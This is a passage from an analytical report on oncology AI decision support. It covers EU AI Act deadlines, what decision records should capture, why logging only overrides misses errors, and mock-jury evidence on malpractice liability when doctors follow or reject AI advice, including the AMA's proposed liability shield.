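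The EU has postponed these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and set another deadline in August 2028. August 2028 is the more likely date for cancer software that counts as a medical device, because the original Act dealt with AI medical devices separately from standalone systems, as products already covered by other EU safety laws. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

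Wery (2026) notes in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that the amendment removes some double regulation as well as changing the date. This may affect how Article 14 applies to medical devices, so a European hospital should check before it plans around the 2028 deadline.

### What a useful record would hold

A useful record would show a reviewer what the oncologist intended, what the AI advised and why the patient received the final treatment. It needs five items, and the oncologist would have to write only two of them.

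| Item | Who or what supplies it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, with the time | The oncologist, before seeing the output | Shows whether the AI changed anything |
| AI output, inputs and software version | The software | Lets a reviewer find wrong inputs and compare versions |
| Reason | The oncologist, when the plan and output conflict | Separates new facts from deference or habit |
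| Final choice | The ordering system | Shows whether the oncologist switched |
| Outcome | Follow-up records | Helps to judge the tool across many patients |

The doctor's plan before seeing the software's recommendation is the item most likely to be missing from existing logs. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes logging the time, the user, the question, the patient data and the sources behind the answer. Those fields would help an engineer find out why the software gave bad advice, but they would not show whether the doctor had already intended to do what it recommended.

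*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* observed that when clinicians agreed with AI information about sepsis, they usually already had a plan that the AI confirmed. Less often, they had no plan and adopted the AI's. A log that recorded only "accepted" would not distinguish these cases, although the AI determined the treatment only in the second. Asking doctors afterwards may not distinguish them either, since people can misremember what influenced them. Having doctors write down a plan before they see the AI's recommendation avoids that problem and may also protect against anchoring.

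The software version matters because an update can change the advice. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* recommends that each output carry a stable version number. If oncologists began overriding a test more often in March, the hospital would want to know whether the developer had changed it in February.

One patient's outcome can't show whether a decision was right, so outcomes are useful only in large numbers. To judge a single decision, reviewers can compare the oncologist's treatment with the AI's without knowing which is which, as the panel did in the Thai study of Watson.

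### Why logging only overrides is misleading

A log that records only overrides omits the cases in which the oncologist gave up a right plan for a wrong recommendation. The earlier calculation with 1,000 invented patients illustrates how many such cases the log could miss. The AI picked the right treatment for 850 patients and the oncologist for 800, with 290 conflicts. Suppose the oncologist switches as often as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, adopting the AI's answer in 34% of conflicts where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

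| What happened | Patients | Right treatment? | In a log of overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | Yes | No |
| Both wrong | 30 | No | No |
| Switched to right advice | 58 | Yes | No |
| Switched to wrong advice | 24 | No | No |
| Overrode wrong advice | 96 | Yes | Yes |
| Overrode right advice | 112 | No | Yes |

The log would cover 208 patients, and reviewers who could identify the right treatment would find 112 errors in it. They would miss the other 54 errors, including all 24 cases of over-reliance, and might conclude that the oncologist's only fault was stubbornness.

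Suppose the hospital then pressed its oncologists to override less, and they halved their overrides of both right and wrong advice. Mistaken overrides in the log would fall from 112 to 56, which would look like a success. But mistaken switches would rise from 24 to 72, and the log would include none of them. Overall, only eight more patients would receive the right treatment.

To find these errors, a hospital would have to review switches as well as overrides, which it can do only if it has recorded the oncologist's first plan. It would also have to check a random sample of cases where the oncologist and the AI agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the 30 patients for whom both were wrong. A 5% sample of the 710 agreements would add about 36 cases and probably catch only one or two of the 30. Over several years, sampling could still reveal a mistake that both keep making.

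Training AI on overrides is also risky. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes treating overrides as evidence of what clinicians prefer and using them to improve the software. This may work when doctors see the results within weeks or months, as in the chronic illnesses the paper addresses. In the example here, though, 112 of the 208 overrides would teach the AI to replace a right recommendation with a wrong one. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* is more cautious and says someone should assess a disagreement before a developer uses it for retraining.

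### The burden on doctors

The main objection to fuller records is that doctors already spend too much time on documentation. Choosing from a list of standard reasons is quick, but the answers can be useless. Poly and colleagues found that "other" was among the common reasons given for overriding alerts, sometimes with no explanation. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* recommends offering a short list without requiring free text, which makes sense for software that staff consult many times a day.

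Cancer treatment decisions are rarer and have more serious consequences. Edge concedes that pathways add paperwork, but he has no qualms about asking for "a few minutes" to explain a treatment that could change or endanger a patient's life. For a conflict over hormone therapy, one specific sentence that a colleague can check against the scan could be enough: "Kept four months of hormones because the prostate is too large to treat safely without shrinking it first."

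If writing down the first plan took 30 seconds and explaining a conflict took three minutes, the records for the 1,000 patients would take about 23 hours. Writing an explanation for every patient would take 50 hours. The times are invented, but most of the saving comes from asking for reasons only when there is a conflict.

The request for an explanation should apply whether the oncologist follows the AI or overrides it. If only overrides require an explanation, accepting the AI's advice is quicker, which gives a tired doctor a reason to defer that has nothing to do with the patient. Doctors may also fear that a written override will count against them in court. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls for doctors to justify "override or reliance" when the stakes are high. Under that rule, an oncologist who cancelled the 70-year-old man's hormone therapy because of the test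 would have to explain the decision as fully as one who kept the therapy despite the test.

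## Who is blamed when the outcome is bad?

Mock-jury experiments suggest that oncologists are judged most harshly when they reject AI advice that agreed with standard treatment. When the AI recommends something unusual, people judge doctors about equally whether they follow the advice or reject it. Most of this evidence comes from surveys in which members of the public judged invented lawsuits. Two of the surveys were about the dose of a cancer drug, and the others were about missed findings on scans. US courts have decided few cases about medical AI.

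### The standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A bad outcome alone is not enough. Whether the doctor breached the duty depends on the standard of care, which traditionally means what other doctors normally do. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done in the circumstances, which leaves more room to depart from custom. Each side usually hires its own medical experts, and the jury decides which to believe. Most claims settle before trial, but both sides bargain based on what they expect a jury would decide.

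The 70-year-old man with prostate cancer can illustrate the four possible cases. The guideline recommends hormone therapy for him, so giving it is standard and omitting it is unusual. Suppose he is harmed whichever option his oncologist chooses.

| AI result | Oncologist's decision | Harm | Oncologist's position if only custom counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones will help | Follows it and gives them | A fracture from thinned bones | Strong |
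| Hormones will help | Rejects it and omits them | The cancer spreads | Weak |
| Hormones won't help | Follows it and omits them | The cancer spreads | Weak |
| Hormones won't help | Rejects it and gives them | A fracture from thinned bones | Strong |

If courts judged doctors only by customary practice, the AI result would not affect who is blamed. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen warned that the law might therefore discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, even when it was better for the patient. But custom can change, and the American guidelines already differ in how much weight they give Artera's test, so experts could disagree in court about whether a careful oncologist would act on a negative result.

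### How mock jurors judged treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested these four cases on a representative sample of US adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a program called Oncology-AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The program recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning less blame.

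In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new US participants. They also recruited German laypeople and doctors, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors |
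|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently by mistake.)

All three groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected standard advice. That doctor had departed from both custom and the AI, so had no obvious authority to cite. A doctor who received unusual advice could cite the AI for accepting it or custom for rejecting it. In 2020 participants rated accepting unusual advice slightly higher than rejecting it, but in the later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent. This suggests that, for an oncologist with a negative hormone result, neither decision is clearly safer in court.

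Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the American pattern had not changed, but the gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Participants in the later experiment answered a differently worded question and were asked to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that attitudes softened. Only one of the 12 ratings is below 4, the middle of the scale, so people who knew that the patient had been harmed still leaned, on average, towards thinking that a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice.

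Participants may also have judged the doctor by the result. In both cases where the doctor rejected the advice, the patient was harmed, and a reader could easily imagine that the advised treatment would have worked. When a doctor accepts a recommendation and the outcome is bad, the AI looks wrong as well as the doctor.

Tobia and colleagues also excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey for failing comprehension checks. That left 401 who read about a doctor accepting standard advice but only 284 who read about a doctor rejecting unusual advice. Exclusions this uneven can distort a randomised comparison, although the researchers report that the results held when they included everyone. Real jurors would hear lawyers and experts explain the case, which might change their judgments.

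The 2020 participants read that Oncology-AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Neither experiment had a group that read about an unauthorised program, so neither can show whether FDA clearance makes jurors less forgiving of a doctor who disagrees with the software.

### When AI flags what a radiologist missed

Studies that include a doctor who worked without AI make jurors' reactions to AI easier to see. In one such study, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented 1,334 US adults with a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One didn't mention AI. In the other four, AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and participants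 either were or weren't told how often it made mistakes.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the figures for cases in which AI flagged the abnormality. The comparisons are in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) and a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
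|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of people who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the lung cancer case when an AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, the share fell by only six and two points. About 133 people read each version of each case, so drops that small could easily be due to chance.

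This lopsidedness means that using AI could leave a radiologist more exposed for each abnormality missed. Let *s* be the share of missed brain bleeds that the AI had flagged. Then the average share of jurors siding with the patient is:

72.9*s* + 50.0(1 − *s*)

This equals the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI when *s* is about 0.28. If the AI flagged more than 28% of the bleeds the radiologist went on to miss, jurors would be harsher on average than if the hospital had no AI. But the radiologist should miss fewer bleeds with the AI's help, so the total number of lost lawsuits could still fall.

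Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to AZmed. That makes sense, because a radiologist who dismisses such a flag will often be right. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, telling participants how often its "all clear" was wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 50.0% to 34.0% for the bleed and from 63.5% to 56.4% for the cancer. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that the error rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability".

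An oncologist's lawyer would find it harder to give an error rate for a test that predicts whether men will benefit from hormone therapy. Doctors can't count wrong predictions about individual men the way they can count false alarms about bleeds. The lawyer would have to explain a confidence interval from a randomised trial, which jurors may find less persuasive than "half of these warnings are false".

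In March 2026, Bernstein's group reported in *Nature Health* that reading a scan twice also protects the radiologist. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the hypothetical case given to 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist checking a possible stroke patient's scan missed a bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of jurors sided against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

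The radiologist still missed the bleed on the second reading, so jurors apparently gave credit for the extra care itself. An oncologist who rechecked the biopsy count after a conflicting AI result, and recorded the check, might get similar credit. That is a good reason to record the check as well as the final choice, but the prospect of credit could also encourage token second looks that protect the doctor without helping the patient.

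### Why a choice between regimens may be different

The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Jurors can't look at a treatment plan and see in the same way that four months of hormone therapy was the wrong choice.

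Jurors in a scan case also know that there was a right answer, whereas in a dispute over treatment both regimens may have been acceptable. The tumour boards that Soff and colleagues surveyed split roughly into thirds over chemotherapy for one colon cancer patient, so a doctor could probably have found respected experts to defend any of the three options. Some courts protect such choices. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a doctor is not liable for following a treatment that a considerable number of respected specialists support, even if others disagree. An AI recommendation for a different regimen wouldn't remove that support.

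Tobia's experiment doesn't settle how jurors would judge a choice between two accepted regimens, because its unusual dose was five times the standard one. Jurors might be much more lenient toward an oncologist who omitted hormone therapy based on a published trial.

Causation is another difference. The chemotherapy experiments took it for granted that the doctor's decision had harmed the patient, but in a real cancer case this may be the hardest thing to prove. If the 70-year-old man skips hormones and his cancer spreads, it might have spread anyway. The chance that skipping them made the difference is roughly:

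(risk without hormones − risk with hormones) ÷ risk without hormones

Spratt and colleagues' trial gives very different answers depending on the AI result.

| Group in the trial | Risk of spread without hormones | Risk with hormones | Chance that omitting them made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 9.8% | 5.9% | 40% |
| Negative AI result | 7.4% | 6.9% | 7% |
| Positive AI result | 14.4% | 4.0% | 72% |

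A patient in a US civil case normally has to show that the doctor's decision more likely than not (a chance above 50%) caused the harm. On these figures, a man could show this if his test result was positive, but not if it was negative. An oncologist who dropped the hormones because of a negative result could therefore use the test in their defence, while a patient whose oncologist dropped them despite a positive result could use it as evidence against the oncologist. The estimates are uncertain, and some states let patients claim for losing a chance of a better outcome even when that chance was below 50%.

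An oncologist who gives hormone therapy despite a negative result faces a different kind of claim. If the man breaks a hip, it may be easier to establish that the treatment weakened his bones, but the oncologist can cite the guideline in defence.

### Doctor, hospital or developer

People consistently regard physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology, according to a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers at Johns Hopkins. The researchers argued that because people see doctors as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". Most of the oncologists in Hantel and colleagues' survey would have held developers responsible instead.

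Whether the shift is undue depends on how much control the doctor had. An oncologist decides whether to prescribe hormone therapy, but can't inspect the algorithm and may not have chosen the tool. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association told Law360 that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. With cancer software, who that is depends on the type of mistake.

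| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A clerk typed a PSA of 0.8 instead of 8 | The clinic that sent the order |
| An update made the software misread slides from one scanner | The developer |
| A hospital required the tool for patients unlike those in its validation study | The hospital, or the developer if it had concealed the limitation |
| The oncologist followed a high risk score and overlooked the patient's heart failure | The oncologist |

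The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, has stricter principles that would make the physician solely liable, according to Ehrenfeld. He objected that this created a new duty for doctors. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and that developers might too.

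Contracts can move the risk back to the doctor, whatever the principle. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, a network of cancer practices, told a conference panel that his organisation's recent contract with Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor. Gallagher reports him saying that more of the risk will fall on practices and doctors as such terms spread. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology called the situation "the wild, wild west" and thought it was unclear whether software makers would be liable at all.

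In a family's wrongful death claim in Alabama, the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The makers of cancer tools might try a similar defence. ArteraAI Prostate is labelled for use with a complete standard-of-care evaluation, which is a sensible safety warning but could also help the company argue that the doctor made the decision.

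Developers can't count on winning this way everywhere. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was talking about AI in general, and experts say there are few precedents on malpractice in fields such as radiology.

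FDA clearance by itself gives a developer little protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to sue under state law over a device cleared through 510(k). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most such claims against devices with full premarket approval, which none of the three cancer tools has. Neither decision dealt with a De Novo device such as ArteraAI Prostate.

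A federal rule under Section 1557, the anti-discrimination part of the Affordable Care Act, already requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms, including AI. The AMA opposed this requirement when the rule was proposed.

### The AMA's proposed shield

In late October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA argues doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which a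 customer agrees to cover the vendor's legal losses.

The AMA went further in November and called for federal and state laws to do the following, Bettelheim reports:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended
- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data
- hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product and it causes a harmful error

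Under the new laws the AMA has called for, an injured patient would claim against the manufacturer, or possibly the health system, rather than sue the doctor for malpractice. The call for these laws implies that doctors have no such general protection yet.

The case for the shield is strongest when the doctor could not have detected the error. The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, inputs the physician may be unable to verify. It would be unfair to blame an oncologist for a mistake inside software that the hospital required them to use. The proposed disclosure rules would also help before anything went wrong, because an oncologist who disagrees with the AI needs its performance data to judge the conflict.

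But if the shield protected the doctor and a licensing agreement protected the developer, as in Alabama, the patient might have nobody to sue. The shield would be fair to patients only if lawmakers also made developers liable and stopped them from contracting out of that liability. The insurance requirement would not be enough, since an insurer pays only when the company it covers is liable.

A liability shield could also encourage deference to AI. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to influence whether physicians follow AI advice, and that shielding them could make them more willing to use the tools. That would be welcome when the advice is good, but if the law protected only oncologists who followed a recommendation, following it would be safer for the doctor even when it was wrong for the patient. A fairer shield would protect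 careful decisions whether the oncologist followed the recommendation or overrode it.

Much would also depend on what "as intended" means. The intended use of both authorised Artera products includes a full assessment of the patient, so an oncologist who accepted the risk category without one would arguably not be using the product as intended. A court would have to decide whether the oncologist had assessed the patient properly, which is close to what it decides in malpractice cases now.

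The AMA, which represents doctors, wants others to carry the burden, and so do the other groups involved. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI performs, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in "black box" systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Does fear of blame change treatment?

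Doctors say they worry about lawsuits over AI. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared legal trouble if their own assessment differed from the software's, and one asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Radiologists already worried about lawsuits before AI became common. In a survey of breast imaging specialists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% said fear of a lawsuit caused them stress.

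That fear could push an oncologist towards whatever the AI recommends. It could also lead to defensive medicine, in which a doctor orders tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order extra scans and examinations whenever AI flags something, which would raise costs and make patients anxious. Some of those follow-ups could be for patients who don't have the problem the AI flagged.

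Fear of blame would probably push oncologists towards more treatment. If an oncologist omitted chemotherapy for a woman with a high AI risk score and her cancer returned, a lawyer would likely present the score as an ignored warning. Chemotherapy might have helped her very little, but a jury would hear about the recurrence and not about the side effects she avoided. The oncologist might therefore give chemotherapy, or order a genomic test in the hope that the result would support omitting it. The test would be purely defensive if the oncologist planned to give chemotherapy whatever the result.

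None of these studies measured whether doctors behave this way. The mock-jury experiments tested jurors rather than doctors, and the interviews and surveys recorded doctors' worries. The experiments on wrong AI advice did test doctors' decisions, but the patients were imaginary and the doctors couldn't be sued, so the results don't include any effect of legal fear.

Deferring to the AI isn't always the safer choice legally, because a lawsuit for malpractice needs an injured patient. A doctor's overall risk is:

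chance of being blamed = chance of harm × chance of blame if harm occurs

Rejecting an AI's recommendation can reduce an oncologist's chance of being blamed, even if jurors judge rejection more harshly, when the alternative is safer. For example, jurors might blame the doctor in 30% of cases that went wrong after following an AI's recommendation of standard treatment, and in 60% after rejecting it. If standard treatment carries a 20% risk of serious harm to this patient and the oncologist's alternative carries 5%, the chance of blame is 6% for following the AI and 3% for rejecting it. Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers on the chemotherapy experiments, similarly advised in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its recommendation, because doing so could prevent harm.

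The conflict of interest arises when the oncologist's alternative is only somewhat better. If that alternative carried a 15% risk of harm instead of 5%, the oncologist would face a 9% chance of blame for rejecting the AI and a 6% chance for following it, even though the alternative would still be better for the patient.
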